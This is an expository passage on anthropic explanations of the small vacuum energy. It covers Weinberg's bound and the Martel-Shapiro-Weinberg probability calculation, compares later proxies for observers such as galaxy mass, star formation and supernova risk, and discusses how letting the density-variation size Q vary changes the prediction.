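Astronomers date a distant galaxy by its redshift z. Space has stretched by a factor of 1 + z since the light left the galaxy, so the density of matter at that time was (1 + z)³ times what it is today. In units of today's matter density, the bound is therefore (π²/3)(1 + z)³. For galaxies that formed at a redshift of 4.5, this is 3.29 × 5.5³, or about 550.

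Finding earlier galaxies loosens the bound, because it shows that some regions were dense enough to form galaxies even if the vacuum energy were larger. Bousso and colleagues note that astronomers have since found dwarf galaxies at redshifts of about 10, and put the corresponding bound at about 5,000.

### From a bound to a distribution

A bound of 550 times the matter density is much better than an estimate that is wrong by 120 orders of magnitude, but it is still a poor prediction. If every value up to 550 were equally likely, the chance of a value as low as the measured 2.3 would be about 0.4%. With a bound of 5,000, it would be about 0.05%. Weinberg (2000), in *The Cosmological Constant Problems*, called the bound "not good enough".

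Values below the bound do not all deserve equal weight. If the vacuum energy is just below the bound, only the densest regions of the universe collapse, so there are few galaxies and presumably few observers. The bound depends on when the earliest galaxies formed, whereas the value that a typical observer measures depends on when most of the matter in galaxies came together. Alexander Vilenkin made this point in 1995 but did not calculate the distribution in detail. He called the assumption that we are typical observers the "principle of mediocrity", which a later section examines.

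George Efstathiou attempted this calculation in the same year. According to Weinberg, he used the number of galaxies about as bright as the Milky Way as a proxy for the number of observers. Efstathiou found that this number falls by a factor of ten when the vacuum energy reaches seven to nine times the present matter density, which seemed to fit what astronomers then knew. But he counted the galaxies that exist when a universe reaches a fixed age, when he should have counted all those that ever form. He also assumed that every region has the same pattern in its cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from recombination. The vacuum energy affects how this pattern looks to later observers, so holding the pattern fixed makes the early density variations depend on the vacuum energy, which they should not. Weinberg thought that neither problem was likely to have caused a large error.

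A third problem did affect the results. Efstathiou used a standard shortcut that extrapolates the early, slow growth of each dense region and counts a galaxy as formed when the extrapolated overdensity reaches a threshold. His threshold rose with the vacuum energy, reaching 3.2 when matter made up a tenth of the total density. The correct threshold for regions that collapse is always between 1.63 and 1.69. Galaxies in his model therefore formed too late, and too small a vacuum energy could stop them from forming. When he repeated the calculation with a threshold of 1.68, the vacuum energy needed to reduce the number of galaxies tenfold roughly doubled.

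Weinberg's own 1996 calculation also included the matter that falls onto a dense region from outside. He found that the mean vacuum energy density measured by observers must exceed 2π²/15, or about 1.3, times the average cosmic density when galaxies collapse. Even if most galaxies collapsed as late as redshift 1, when matter was eight times denser than today, the mean would be more than ten times the present matter density. Observations available in 1996 allowed no more than about three times that density. The median is lower than the mean, which reduces the discrepancy, but Weinberg concluded that most galaxies would have to form quite late for the value we observe to be close to the expected one.

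### The calculation by Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg

Martel and colleagues released the full calculation in January 1997 and published it in a journal in 1998. They use a flat prior and assume that the number of observers is proportional to the collapsed fraction F, the share of all matter that ever ends up in sufficiently large collapsed objects. The probability of each value of the vacuum energy is therefore proportional to F.

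Physicists can calculate the collapsed fraction, so they use it in place of the unknown number of observers. Martel and colleagues justify this by arguing that a galaxy's later history hardly depends on the vacuum energy, so a given mass of galactic matter should produce the same number of observers in any region. They also hold the other constants fixed and assume that all regions start with the same density variations. This assumption about density is reasonable because even the largest vacuum energy that allows galaxies to form would have been negligible compared with the density of matter at recombination. Using a fraction instead of a total amount of matter means counting observers per unit of matter. Martel and colleagues admit that they had not thought through how to treat an infinite region with infinitely many observers.

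The next step is to work out how much matter each dense region collects. By Weinberg's condition, a sphere collapses only if its overdensity exceeds

δ_min = (729ρ_V / 500ρ)^(1/3).

In the model, a shell of equal volume surrounds each sphere and is less dense than average by the same amount, so that sphere and shell together have exactly the average density. If the sphere collapses, it may pull in part of the shell. The share of their combined mass that collapses is

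δ / (δ + δ_min).

A sphere that barely passes the threshold collapses without its shell, which gives a share of one half, while one far above the threshold eventually pulls in almost all of its shell, so the share approaches one. Real regions are not perfect spheres, but the details have little effect on the result. Making the shells infinitely large or negligibly small changes the mean vacuum energy by less than 15%.

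The widely used Press–Schechter approximation treats this infall more crudely, by always doubling the mass in dense regions. Martel and Shapiro showed that doubling is correct in a flat universe containing only matter but adds too much mass after freeze-out. In a universe like ours, their model put 5.6% of all matter in the largest clusters of galaxies, 55% of what Press–Schechter gives. These clusters are so rare that the regions that form them barely pass the threshold and collect little matter from their shells.

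To get F, Martel and colleagues average over all the dense regions in the universe. Observations and the theory of inflation both suggest that the early density variations followed a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. With a standard deviation of σ at recombination,

F(ρ_V) = √(2/π) (1/σ) ∫ exp(−δ²/2σ²) δ/(δ + δ_min) dδ,

where the integral runs from δ_min to infinity. If all overdensities are expressed as multiples of σ, the only number left in this formula is δ_min/σ. Its cube is 729ρ_V / (500σ³ρ), so the vacuum energy matters only in comparison with σ³ρ. This one quantity summarises everything the calculation needs to know about the early universe. Nor does it matter exactly when σ and ρ are evaluated around the time of recombination. With t standing for the age of the universe, σ grows as t^(2/3) while ρ falls as 1/t², so σ³ρ stays constant.

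The mean of the resulting distribution is 3.01σ³ρ and the median is 1.49σ³ρ. The distribution is very broad:

| Vacuum energy divided by the mean | Share of observers who measure less |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.8% |
| 0.04 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 5 | 98% |

Large values are improbable because they prevent galaxies from forming. Values very close to zero are also improbable, because the flat prior gives them little weight. The middle 90% of observers measure values between 0.02 and 3.7 times the mean.

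### The smallest galaxy that counts

Converting these multiples into a density requires σ, which depends on the size of the regions considered. Density varies much more between small regions than between large ones, where the differences average out. The right σ is therefore the one for the smallest objects that can produce observers. A very small galaxy may not qualify, because its gravity may be too weak to hold the carbon and other heavy elements that its stars scatter. Nobody knew the minimum size. Martel and colleagues said that only our own galaxy was certain to qualify, and they tried several possibilities, from a globular cluster (a compact ball of up to about a million stars) to a small group of galaxies.

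They obtained the strength of the variations from the COBE satellite's map of the microwave background. COBE could detect variations only on scales much larger than galaxies, so they used the theory of cold dark matter, an unseen form of matter that moves slowly, to extend the measurements to smaller scales. Translating the map into conditions at recombination also depends on how the universe has expanded since then, and therefore on the local vacuum energy, which was the quantity in question. They therefore repeated the calculation for many assumed values of the local vacuum energy.

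The table shows what our vacuum energy would have to be, as a multiple of today's matter density, for us to measure exactly the mean or the median. The values are for an expansion rate of 70 km/s per megaparsec (Mpc, about 3.3 million light years). The smoothing radius is the scale over which the density is averaged.

| Smallest object that counts | Smoothing radius | Equal to the mean | Equal to the median |
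|---|---|---|---|
| Globular cluster | 0.01 Mpc | 13.9 | 12.1 |
| Bright inner part of a galaxy like ours | 1 Mpc | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| All the matter in a volume that typically holds one such galaxy | 2 Mpc | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Small group of galaxies | 3 Mpc | 5.0 | 4.0 |

For a galaxy like ours, the mean of 7.3 implies that the vacuum makes up 88% of the universe's total energy density. If the density variations were somewhat weaker on small scales than the simplest theory suggests, as COBE's data allowed, this share would fall to 83%. Martel and colleagues had little confidence in such figures as predictions, because an ordinary observer can easily measure a value far from the mean.

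They put more weight on a different comparison, in which they calculated the probability of the vacuum energies that observations then favoured. For galaxies like ours, the favoured values were 1% to 4% of the mean, and the calculated distribution gave a chance of about 3% to 9% of measuring a value that low or lower. With a smoothing radius of 2 Mpc, the favoured values were 1.5% to 10% of the mean, and the chance was about 4% to 18%. With 3 Mpc, they were 3% to 15%, and the chance was about 7% to 24%.

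These percentages are consistent with the table, even though 2.3 is about a third of 7.3, because the mean is not fixed at 7.3. If our vacuum energy is lower than that, the same COBE map implies stronger density variations at recombination, which allow galaxies to form at larger vacuum energies. The mean then rises to dozens of times the present matter density.

In 2000, after astronomers had measured the vacuum energy, Weinberg reported that the calculation gave a 5% to 12% probability, depending on how one estimates σ, that the vacuum would make up 70% or less of the energy density. He judged our value to be "a little low, but not implausibly so". The result also depends on which galaxies count. Including smaller ones makes σ larger and our vacuum energy less typical, and opinions of the fit have differed accordingly. De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting the cosmological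 constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure*, call the fit reasonable, while Bousso and colleagues hold that the method favours values larger than observations allow unless one makes strong assumptions about where observers can live.

### What astronomers knew at the time

When Weinberg published his bound in 1987, no one had detected a vacuum energy. The most relevant measurement came from Edwin Loh, who had counted galaxies at different distances. His 1986 result suggested that the vacuum supplied about 10% of the total energy density, with an uncertainty range of −30% to 30%. In a flat universe, even a 30% share would make the vacuum energy density only 0.43 times the matter density, less than a thousandth of Weinberg's bound.

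Weinberg's *Anthropic bound on the cosmological constant* notes that a vacuum energy within one or two orders of magnitude of the bound would help with two puzzles of the time, the universe's missing mass and its age, but that galaxy counts might rule it out. The paper concludes that if they did, anthropic considerations would not explain why the vacuum energy is so small. Astronomers later measured a value about 1/240 of the bound of 550, slightly outside the range Weinberg had mentioned.

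By the time of the 1997 calculation, there was indirect evidence for a positive vacuum energy. Jeremiah Ostriker and Paul Steinhardt had argued in 1995 that a vacuum share of 65%, give or take 10%, would reconcile several observations with the theory of cold dark matter. These included the way galaxies cluster, the proportion of ordinary matter in galaxy clusters, and the ages of the oldest stars, at least 12 billion years, which were hard to fit into a universe without vacuum energy. But the number of distant quasars whose light is bent by galaxies in front of them suggested that the share was below 75%, and an early study of exploding stars by Saul Perlmutter's team suggested that it was below 50%. Martel and colleagues left this study out as too preliminary and described the overall evidence as "still equivocal".

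Two teams found the decisive evidence in 1998 when they measured the distances of type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that all reach similar brightness. Their results fitted an accelerating universe with about 70% vacuum energy and 30% matter. Weinberg said in 2000 that this was "encouraging" for the anthropic explanation but did not prove it.

Vilenkin claims in *Anthropic predictions* (2004) that anthropic reasoning predicted a non-zero vacuum energy well before anyone observed it. The claim is broadly fair, because Weinberg's 1987 argument already implied that the vacuum energy should not be far below the largest value that lets galaxies form, although the measurement available then was consistent with zero. The later distribution gives only about a 0.4% chance of measuring less than a thousandth of the mean.

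It is harder to claim that anyone predicted the size of the vacuum energy. Martel and colleagues calculated their distribution after Ostriker and Steinhardt had proposed a value close to the correct one, and they used that proposal as the range to test. The distribution is also so broad that its middle 90% spans a factor of nearly 200, and its position depends on a minimum galaxy size that nobody knew. But they did say in advance that the argument would have failed to explain our vacuum energy if it turned out to be more than 100 times smaller than the mean. By their own estimates for galaxies like ours, it is 25 to 100 times smaller, so it passed this test, though only barely if the true factor is near 100. They added that even a highly probable value could not confirm that other regions exist, because we can observe only one.

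## What stands in for observers, and how much the choice matters

Nobody knows how many observers our own universe contains, let alone a universe with a different vacuum energy. Every calculation therefore uses a proxy, a quantity that physicists can work out and hope is proportional to the number of observers. Martel and colleagues used the mass in galaxies. Later researchers have tried the mass in stars, the mass in stars that are safe from supernovae, and the number of observations a universe allows. Most of them kept the flat prior and varied only the vacuum energy, so we can compare their results for the probability that an observer measures a vacuum energy no larger than ours (α ≤ 1).

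With a flat prior, this chance is the area under a graph of the proxy between α = 0 and α = 1, divided by the total area. The more observers there are in universes with a large vacuum energy, the more unusual our small value is.

### Galaxies above a minimum mass

Small clumps of matter collapse first, while the universe is still dense, so they can form even when the vacuum energy is large. If the proxy includes small galaxies, it stays high at large α, and our value looks unusual.

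Bousso and colleagues compared three minimum masses for a galaxy that can host observers. Astronomers have found dwarf galaxies with only about 10⁷ times the mass of the Sun. If these can host observers, the observed vacuum energy is nearly 1,000 times smaller than the predicted median, or 3.5 standard deviations below it. There is some evidence that galaxies lighter than 10⁹ solar masses lose the heavy elements that supernovae scatter. Excluding these galaxies reduces the gap to 2.9 standard deviations, which is still a factor of more than 100. With a minimum of 10¹² solar masses, about the mass of our own galaxy, the gap is 1.8 standard deviations, or a factor of 22, but they saw no compelling reason to think that life needs such a large galaxy. They concluded that the method either conflicts with the data or relies on a questionable assumption about life, and they proposed counting entropy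 production instead, which a later section explains.

In *Testing anthropic reasoning for the cosmological constant* (2016), Sudoh, Totani and colleagues found the same pattern. When they raised the minimum mass from 5 × 10⁸ to 5 × 10¹² solar masses, the median fell from 197 to 10.9 times the observed value, and the chance of a value no larger than the observed one (α ≤ 1) rose from 0.58% to 7.7%. They considered any such minimum ad hoc, because stars also exist in galaxies a thousand times smaller than ours.

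One way to avoid an arbitrary choice is to infer the mass from observations. Peacock (2007), in *Testing anthropic predictions for Λ and the CMB temperature*, found that for a single galaxy mass of 1.9 × 10¹² Suns, the growth of collapsed matter closely matches the observed growth in the total mass of stars. This makes sense if most stars form in large galaxies, because the first stars in a small galaxy heat its gas and hold back further star formation. With this mass, the chance of α ≤ 1 is about 10%, and Peacock's formulas give a median of about 11. He expected a tenfold change in the galaxy mass to make little difference. In the calculation by Sudoh and colleagues, such a change roughly doubles or halves the chance, a modest effect compared with that of varying the minimum mass over its full possible range.

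Peacock also included negative vacuum energies, which Martel and colleagues had left out. As such a universe shrinks, matter clumps so efficiently that nearly all of it ends up in galaxies shortly before the final collapse. A flat prior extends to very large negative values, so counting all these galaxies would put practically all the probability on negative values.

Galaxies that form just before the universe recollapses leave no time for life to develop, so Peacock stopped counting new galaxies once the background radiation had warmed to some maximum temperature T. The time remaining is about (18.6 K/T)^(3/2) billion years, or 2.5 billion years at 10 K. About 1% of observers would find a negative vacuum energy if T is 1.5 K, half would if it is 8.5 K, and about 94% would if it is 30 K. Leaving out negative values is therefore safe only if observers take many billions of years to appear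 after their galaxy forms. The chance of finding a vacuum energy as close to zero as ours, whether positive or negative, peaks at 20% when T is 4 K and declines at higher temperatures.

### Counting stars

Most of a galaxy's mass is dark matter, which does not form stars. Sudoh and colleagues therefore switched to the mass of stars formed in the first 15 billion years. They calculated it with a simplified model that follows dark-matter clumps as they merge and applies formulas for how the gas inside them cools, turns into stars and escapes when supernovae explode. They adjusted these formulas to reproduce observed galaxies, then used them unchanged for every value of α.

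This removed the need for a minimum mass. Supernovae easily drive gas out of small galaxies, which therefore contain plenty of dark matter but few stars. At α = 100, only small galaxies form, so star formation drops sharply. The median α was 11, and the chance of α ≤ 1 was 6.7%. Counting only galaxies with more than 10¹¹ solar masses of stars raised that chance only to 8.0%. Because planets and living things need heavy elements, Sudoh and colleagues also tried weighting each galaxy's stars by its share of these elements, which raised the chance to 9.7%. Stopping the count at 10 or 20 billion years changed the main result by no more than half a percentage point.

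Stars may also differ in how safe they are for life. Totani, Omiya and colleagues (2018), in *Lethal radiation from nearby supernovae helps to explain the small cosmological constant*, considered the effect of supernovae. A supernova within about 30 light years of the Earth could seriously damage the ozone layer. Earlier estimates suggest that this happens about once in 500 million years in the Sun's neighbourhood, which is roughly how long life has existed on land.

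The danger increases with the vacuum energy. When α is large, galaxies can form only early, while matter is still dense, and they stay dense afterwards. At α = 50, every clump of dark matter is more than ten times as dense as one that collapses in our universe 10 billion years after the big bang. If stars are packed more tightly to the same degree, each planet has more supernovae nearby. Totani and colleagues multiplied the mass of each group of stars by the probability that a planet there escapes every lethal explosion,

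P = exp(−N), with N = N_Sun × (density of stars)/(density of stars near the Sun).

N_Sun is the expected number of lethal explosions near the Sun during the time observers take to evolve. The chance of α ≤ 1 rises from 6.7% to 19% with N_Sun = 1, and to 41% with N_Sun = 3.

The better fit makes our vacuum energy ordinary, but it also implies that we were lucky to survive. If N_Sun is 3, only 5% of planets in surroundings like ours escape. Totani and colleagues also gave old and young groups of stars the same supernova rate, although most supernovae come from young stars. Astronomers could test their proposal within our galaxy. If it is right, the density of stars around the Sun should be close to the highest that observers can tolerate, so planets in more crowded regions should show signs of life less often.

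Other groups ran full simulations, which follow gas and dark matter through a large volume of space. Barnes, Elahi and colleagues (2018), in *Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant*, simulated universes with α between 0 and 300. They included the energy that giant black holes release as they take in gas, which suppresses star formation in large galaxies. In our universe, star formation peaked 3.5 billion years after the big bang, before the expansion began to accelerate, so even a tenfold increase in the vacuum energy has little effect on the number of stars. Barnes and colleagues concluded that the effect on galaxies is not sharp enough to explain the observed value by itself. The median α was 59, and the chance of α ≤ 1 was 1.9%. When they gave more weight to stars rich in heavy elements, the median was 45 and the chance was 2.5%. The same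 simulations gave chances of 73% to 93% with two other rules for counting observers across a multiverse, a kind of rule discussed in a later section.

*The fate of baryons in counterfactual universes* (Oh, Peacock and colleagues, 2022) used a different code and followed universes with α up to 100 for about 100 billion years. It found a median of 8.0 and a 13% chance that α ≤ 1. With Peacock's method, which uses a single galaxy mass, the median was 12.6 and the chance was 8.2%, so the added detail changed each result by less than a factor of two.

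They also tested whether a large vacuum energy matters only because it leaves the universe less clumpy. In four extra simulations, they kept the vacuum energy at its observed value and weakened the density variations directly. The history of star formation was different, so the final clumpiness of matter does not by itself determine how many stars form.

Simulations cannot follow individual stars, so they rely on approximate rules, which researchers often adjust to match the galaxies around us. Barnes and colleagues argue that these rules should still hold when the vacuum energy changes, because they describe conditions inside gas clouds, which are far too small for the vacuum energy to affect. This is plausible, but the rules could still be wrong for galaxies unlike ours. The two sets of simulations give probabilities of α ≤ 1 that differ by a factor of almost seven.

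### Star formation over the whole life of a universe

In *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024) obtained the least favourable result for a proxy based on stars. They used equations instead of a simulation, which let them cover values of α from 0 to 100,000 and include every star that will ever form.

Their model multiplies the number of dark-matter clumps (haloes) of each mass by the average rate at which a halo of that mass forms stars. Early haloes are dense and their gas cools quickly, so the rate depends on how fast cold gas turns into stars. In later haloes, the rate depends on how fast hot gas cools. Winds from supernovae remove gas from the lighter haloes. The model reproduces the observed history of star formation to within about a factor of two.

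The proxy is the share of ordinary matter that eventually becomes stars. It peaks at about 27% near α = 0.1 and is 23% in our universe. With no vacuum energy, it is about a third of the peak. Without acceleration, haloes never stop merging, and each merger leaves them larger and more diffuse. Their gas becomes so thin that it cools very slowly, and star formation fades.

A large vacuum energy stops the mergers early. The existing haloes are small but dense, so their gas cools well and they keep forming stars for a long time. At α = 100, half of all stars form after the universe is about 20 billion years old. Total star formation still falls as α rises because large haloes never form, but it falls slowly because the remaining haloes form stars efficiently. The share of matter that becomes stars drops below 5% only when α exceeds 100, and below a tenth of its peak only when α exceeds 500.

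Our universe's value is therefore close to the best one for making stars, but that does not make it likely. Under a flat prior, α is 900 times as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 as between 0 and 1. Each universe in the higher range makes fewer stars, but there are so many of these universes that together they contain far more observers. The median observed α is 539, and about two-thirds of observers measure between 73 and 2,306 times our value. Only 0.5% measure a value as small as ours. Sorini and colleagues conclude that either the anthropic approach is invalid or other constants must vary too.

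The result depends heavily on the prior. With a prior flat in the energy scale E, which favours small values, the median falls to 2.8 and the chance of α ≤ 1 rises to 39%. But this prior gives zero a special status, and Sorini and colleagues know of no compelling argument for it, or for assuming that the vacuum energy must be positive. They warn against choosing a prior because it gives the desired answer.

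They also acknowledge that their model does not explicitly include the energy from giant black holes. They tuned its supernova winds to match real galaxies, which contain black holes, so the model may account for some of this energy indirectly. However, simulations suggest that the way the energy spreads matters as well as the amount. If black holes suppress star formation in the far future, they would prevent more stars from forming in universes with a large vacuum energy, where most stars form late, and the value we observe would look less unusual.

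Black holes are unlikely to explain the whole disagreement, though. Oh and colleagues left them out too and found the highest chance of the three groups, while Barnes and colleagues included them and found only 1.9%. The length of time covered does not explain it either, because when Sorini and colleagues stopped counting at 20.7 billion years, as Barnes and colleagues did, the chance rose only from 0.5% to 0.7%.

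The probability of α ≤ 1 depends heavily on how many observers there are at very large α. In the model of Sorini and colleagues, half of observers live at α above 539, but the simulations stopped at 100 and 300. The model has 16% of observers measuring less than 73 times our value. If no observers existed above α = 73, the chance of α ≤ 1 would be about 3% instead of 0.5%. Simulations at α = 1,000 would help check whether haloes there form stars as efficiently as in the model.

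Sorini and colleagues also left out negative values. Structure never stops growing in a shrinking universe, so including these values would require calculating how many stars can form before the final collapse. Peacock's results suggest that this could shift a large share of observers to negative values, or hardly any, depending on how late a galaxy can form and still produce observers.

### Counting observations instead of observers

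All these proxies imply that our vacuum energy is smaller than the predicted median. In *Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Λ*, Starkman and Trotta instead weighted each universe by the maximum number of observations that anyone could make during its lifetime. With this proxy, our vacuum energy is far larger than expected.

Every observation uses energy, and accelerating expansion limits how much a civilisation can ever collect, because it carries distant matter permanently out of reach. The energy needed for one observation is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings, so a patient civilisation would store its energy and wait for the universe to cool. A universe with a positive vacuum energy never cools below a certain minimum, the de Sitter temperature T_dS. The maximum number of observations is then

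N_max = E_max/(k T_dS),

where E_max is the energy that the civilisation can collect and k is Boltzmann's constant. Starkman and Trotta assumed that civilisations are too rare to compete for the same energy.

Reducing the vacuum energy increases N_max by keeping more matter accessible and by lowering the minimum temperature. When α is well below 1, the energy within reach is proportional to 1/√α and the minimum temperature is proportional to √α, so N_max is proportional to 1/α. When α is well above 1, N_max falls much faster as α increases, because the expansion has already thinned out most of the matter by the time observers appear.

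This is why the result errs in the opposite direction from that of Sorini and colleagues. A flat prior gives each tenfold range of α ten times the probability of the range below it. The number of stars changes too slowly to offset this until α is in the hundreds, so most observers find a large vacuum energy. N_max, by contrast, rises tenfold each time α falls tenfold, which exactly cancels the effect of the prior. Every tenfold range well below our value then has the same probability, and values well above ours have almost none.

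The total probability would be infinite if α could be arbitrarily small, as it would be with a prior flat in log α, so the calculation needs a lower limit on α. Starkman and Trotta took one from string theory. If there are 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua, the smallest positive vacuum energy might be around 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ in Planck units, which corresponds to α = 10⁻³⁷⁷. α can then be up to 377 orders of magnitude below our value, and the chance of measuring a value at least as large as ours is only 9 × 10⁻⁶. This assumes observers start collecting energy when the universe is as old as ours is now. If they start at a tenth of that age, the chance is 5 × 10⁻⁴, and if they start at ten times that age, it is 4 × 10⁻¹².

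How unlikely our value looks depends largely on the lower limit. The same formula gives a chance of about 0.14% with a limit of α = 10⁻⁶ and about 0.6% with a limit of 10⁻³. The second figure makes our value about as unusual as Sorini and colleagues found it, but in the opposite direction. With no lower limit, the chance would be zero.

### The results side by side

The table covers only positive vacuum energies. Totani and colleagues reported the peak of their distribution instead of its median. The peaks are at α of about 4 and 2 in the two cases shown.

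| Source | Proxy | Prior | Median α | Chance of α ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoh and colleagues | Mass in galaxies above 5 × 10⁸ Suns | flat in α | 197 | 0.58% |
| Sudoh and colleagues | Mass in galaxies above 5 × 10¹¹ Suns | flat in α | 27 | 3.4% |
| Sudoh and colleagues | Mass in galaxies above 5 × 10¹² Suns | flat in α | 10.9 | 7.7% |
| Peacock | Mass in galaxies, with the minimum inferred from observed stars | flat in α | about 11 | about 10% |
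| Sudoh and colleagues | Stars formed in 15 billion years | flat in α | 11 | 6.7% |
| Totani and colleagues | The same, with one lethal supernova expected near the Sun | flat in α | – | 19% |
| Totani and colleagues | The same, with three expected | flat in α | – | 41% |
| Barnes and colleagues | Stars in simulations with black holes | flat in α | 59 | 1.9% |
| Oh and colleagues | Stars in simulations without black holes | flat in α | 8.0 | 13% |
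| Sorini and colleagues | All stars that ever form | flat in α | 539 | 0.5% |
| Sorini and colleagues | All stars that ever form | flat in E | 2.8 | 39% |
| Starkman and Trotta | Maximum number of observations | flat in α, above 10⁻³⁷⁷ | about 10⁻¹⁹⁰ | over 99.999% |

### Whether some proxies are better than others

Starkman and Trotta argued that their proxy was no worse than the usual one, though they did not claim it was right. They also argued that neither physics nor probability theory gives a reason to prefer either. Because the two proxies give completely different answers, they concluded that anthropic reasoning is ill-defined and cannot explain the vacuum energy or, probably, any other constant.

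In the companion paper *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?*, Trotta and Starkman traced the problem to the reference class, the set of observers among whom we are supposed to be typical. They asked whether future generations count as separate observers when they inherit our measurements, and whether a whole civilisation might count as a single observer. Each answer weights the universes differently.

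Peacock replied that we should count observers rather than observations, because the moments in one person's life are not independent. Anyone who finds the vacuum energy surprisingly low today will find the same tomorrow, so measuring it again adds no information. Trotta and Starkman also counted remembering the value, or telling someone else about it, as an observation. This makes it more believable that a civilisation would go on "observing" for as long as it lasts, but it does not answer Peacock's objection, because remembering a result is even less independent than measuring it again.

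Their proxy also fits poorly with the date of our own measurement. They assumed that a civilisation makes its observations only after its surroundings have cooled to the de Sitter temperature. In our universe this is around 10⁻³⁰ K, and the background radiation will take more than a trillion years to cool that far. A measurement made after 13.8 billion years, at 2.7 K, would be extremely atypical even if the vacuum energy were exactly what the proxy predicted. It is hard to see why we should treat our measurement as a random draw from the observations their proxy counts.

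An argument similar to the one Martel and colleagues gave for galaxies also supports counting stars. If only the vacuum energy varies, a star should produce the same average number of observers in every universe. Peacock points out that we then don't need to know this number, or even what an observer is. This reasoning does not extend to universes where other constants differ, and it could fail even when only the vacuum energy varies if crowded galaxies are dangerous, as Totani and colleagues propose. But it makes counting stars better justified than using the maximum number of observations, so the charge that all proxies are equally arbitrary goes too far.

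The objection still has some force for the star-based proxies. With a flat prior, they give chances from 0.5%, a serious conflict with observation, to 41%, an excellent fit. Better simulations could reduce the part of this disagreement that concerns astrophysics, mainly how many stars form when α is in the hundreds or thousands. But the highest figures depend on how often a nearby supernova prevents observers from evolving, which no simulation of galaxies can determine.

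## When several constants vary together

The calculations so far varied only the vacuum energy, keeping every other constant at its measured value. But if one constant varies across a multiverse, others may well vary too, and a change in one can compensate for a change in another. The clearest example is Q, the size of the initial density variations from which galaxies grew, which is about one part in 100,000 in our universe. Letting Q vary can make our vacuum energy look hundreds of times less likely.

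### A larger Q tolerates more vacuum energy

Weinberg's condition implies that the largest vacuum energy at which a region can still collapse grows as the cube of its overdensity. Overdensities are proportional to Q, so the largest vacuum energy that lets galaxies form grows as Q³. If Q is ten times larger, galaxies form much earlier, while matter is still dense, and can do so with up to a thousand times as much vacuum energy. A flat prior on the vacuum energy gives this wider range a thousand times as much probability. Unless large values of Q are rare, most observers should therefore find both a larger Q and a far larger vacuum energy than we do.

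Max Tegmark and Martin Rees proposed limits on Q in *Why is the CMB fluctuation level 10⁻⁵?* (1998). If Q is below about 10⁻⁶, few stars form, and any clusters of stars are too loosely bound to keep the material supernovae scatter. If Q is above about 10⁻⁴, galaxies are so dense that passing stars are likely to disrupt the orbits of planets before life has had billions of years to develop. Above 10⁻³, many enormous black holes form. Our value is in the middle of the permitted range on a logarithmic scale, so Q could rise about tenfold and still be within the limits.

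Graesser, Hsu and colleagues calculated the effect on the vacuum energy in *Anthropic Distribution for Cosmological Constant and Primordial Density Perturbations* (2004). They took their prior for Q from simple models of inflation, in which a field φ with energy λφ²ᵖ drives the expansion (p is a whole number) and Q is proportional to √λ. Because the observed Q requires a tiny λ, around 10⁻¹⁴ in one common version, they applied Weinberg's argument to λ and gave it a flat prior, which makes the prior for Q proportional to Q. But if λ cannot be negative, zero is a special value and the prior need not be flat there, so they also tried a prior for Q proportional to 1/Q^0.9.

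Adding up the observers at every vacuum energy multiplies the prior for Q by Q³. With the first prior, the share of observers at each value is proportional to Q⁴. If Q can be up to ten times ours, the chance of a value no larger than ours is (1/10)⁵, or one in 100,000. The table gives the results for smoothing radii of 1 and 2 Mpc.

| Prior for Q | Range of Q, relative to ours | Chance of a vacuum energy no larger than ours | Chance of a Q no larger than ours |
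|---|---|---|---|
| Q fixed at our value | – | 5–10% | – |
| proportional to 1/Q³ | 1/10 to 10 | 5–7% | about 9% |
| proportional to 1/Q^0.9 | 1/10 to 10 | 0.1–0.3% | 0.08% |
| proportional to 1/Q^0.9 | 1/15 to 15 | 0.04–0.1% | 0.02% |
| proportional to Q | 1/10 to 10 | 0.05–0.1% | 0.001% |
| proportional to Q | 1/15 to 15 | 0.01–0.04% | 0.0001% |

In the last four rows, the mean vacuum energy is between 4,000 and 40,000 times the observed value. A prior that falls as 1/Q³ restores the original prediction, and earlier work on varying Q had assumed priors at least this steep. But the simple inflation models give no reason to expect such a prior.

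### Predicting a ratio instead

Garriga and Vilenkin replied in *Anthropic prediction for Λ and the Q catastrophe* (2006) that the original calculation had really predicted a ratio, and that this prediction survives. Let σ be the size of the density variations on the scale of galaxies, which is proportional to Q, and let

y = Λ/(ρσ³),

where ρ is the density of matter and Λ stands for the vacuum energy. As in the calculation by Martel and colleagues, the fraction of matter that ends up in large galaxies depends only on this ratio. It is proportional to erfc(0.8y^(1/3)), where erfc is a standard function that falls from 1 towards zero as y increases. If the prior is flat in Λ at every value of σ, the joint distribution is

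dP ∝ P_prior(σ) erfc(0.8y^(1/3)) dΛ dσ.

For a given σ, Λ equals yρσ³, so a small change in Λ equals ρσ³ times the corresponding change in y. Replacing dΛ in this way gives

dP ∝ [σ³ P_prior(σ) dσ] × [erfc(0.8y^(1/3)) dy].

Because the first bracket does not contain y and the second does not contain σ, the distribution of y does not depend on the prior for Q. In this distribution, 95% of observers measure a y between 0.043 and 16, and our own y is well within this range.

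Graesser and colleagues accepted the algebra but pointed out that predicting the ratio y does not explain why both constants are so small. An observer in a universe with ten times our Q and a thousand times our vacuum energy would measure the same y as we do. The remedy therefore preserves part of the original prediction but does not explain the size of Q.

The factorisation also requires the number of observers per unit of matter to be a function of y times a function of Q. A simple cut-off on Q, such as the one Tegmark and Rees proposed, meets this condition because it belongs in the first bracket. A limit on the density of galaxies is harder to accommodate because that density depends on both constants.

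### The Q catastrophe

The first bracket is the distribution of Q itself, which simple models of inflation predict badly. In these models, with a flat prior for λ, a value of Q near the upper limit of 10⁻⁴ is 100,000 times as probable as one near 10⁻⁵. Garriga and Vilenkin call this the large-Q catastrophe.

They did not accept the flat prior, though, because λ also controls how much space expands during inflation. A smaller λ means more expansion, so regions with a small λ end up with much more volume, and zero is a special value after all. If the energy of the field is λφⁿ, the prior becomes

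P_prior(Q) ∝ exp(C Q^(−4/(n+2))),

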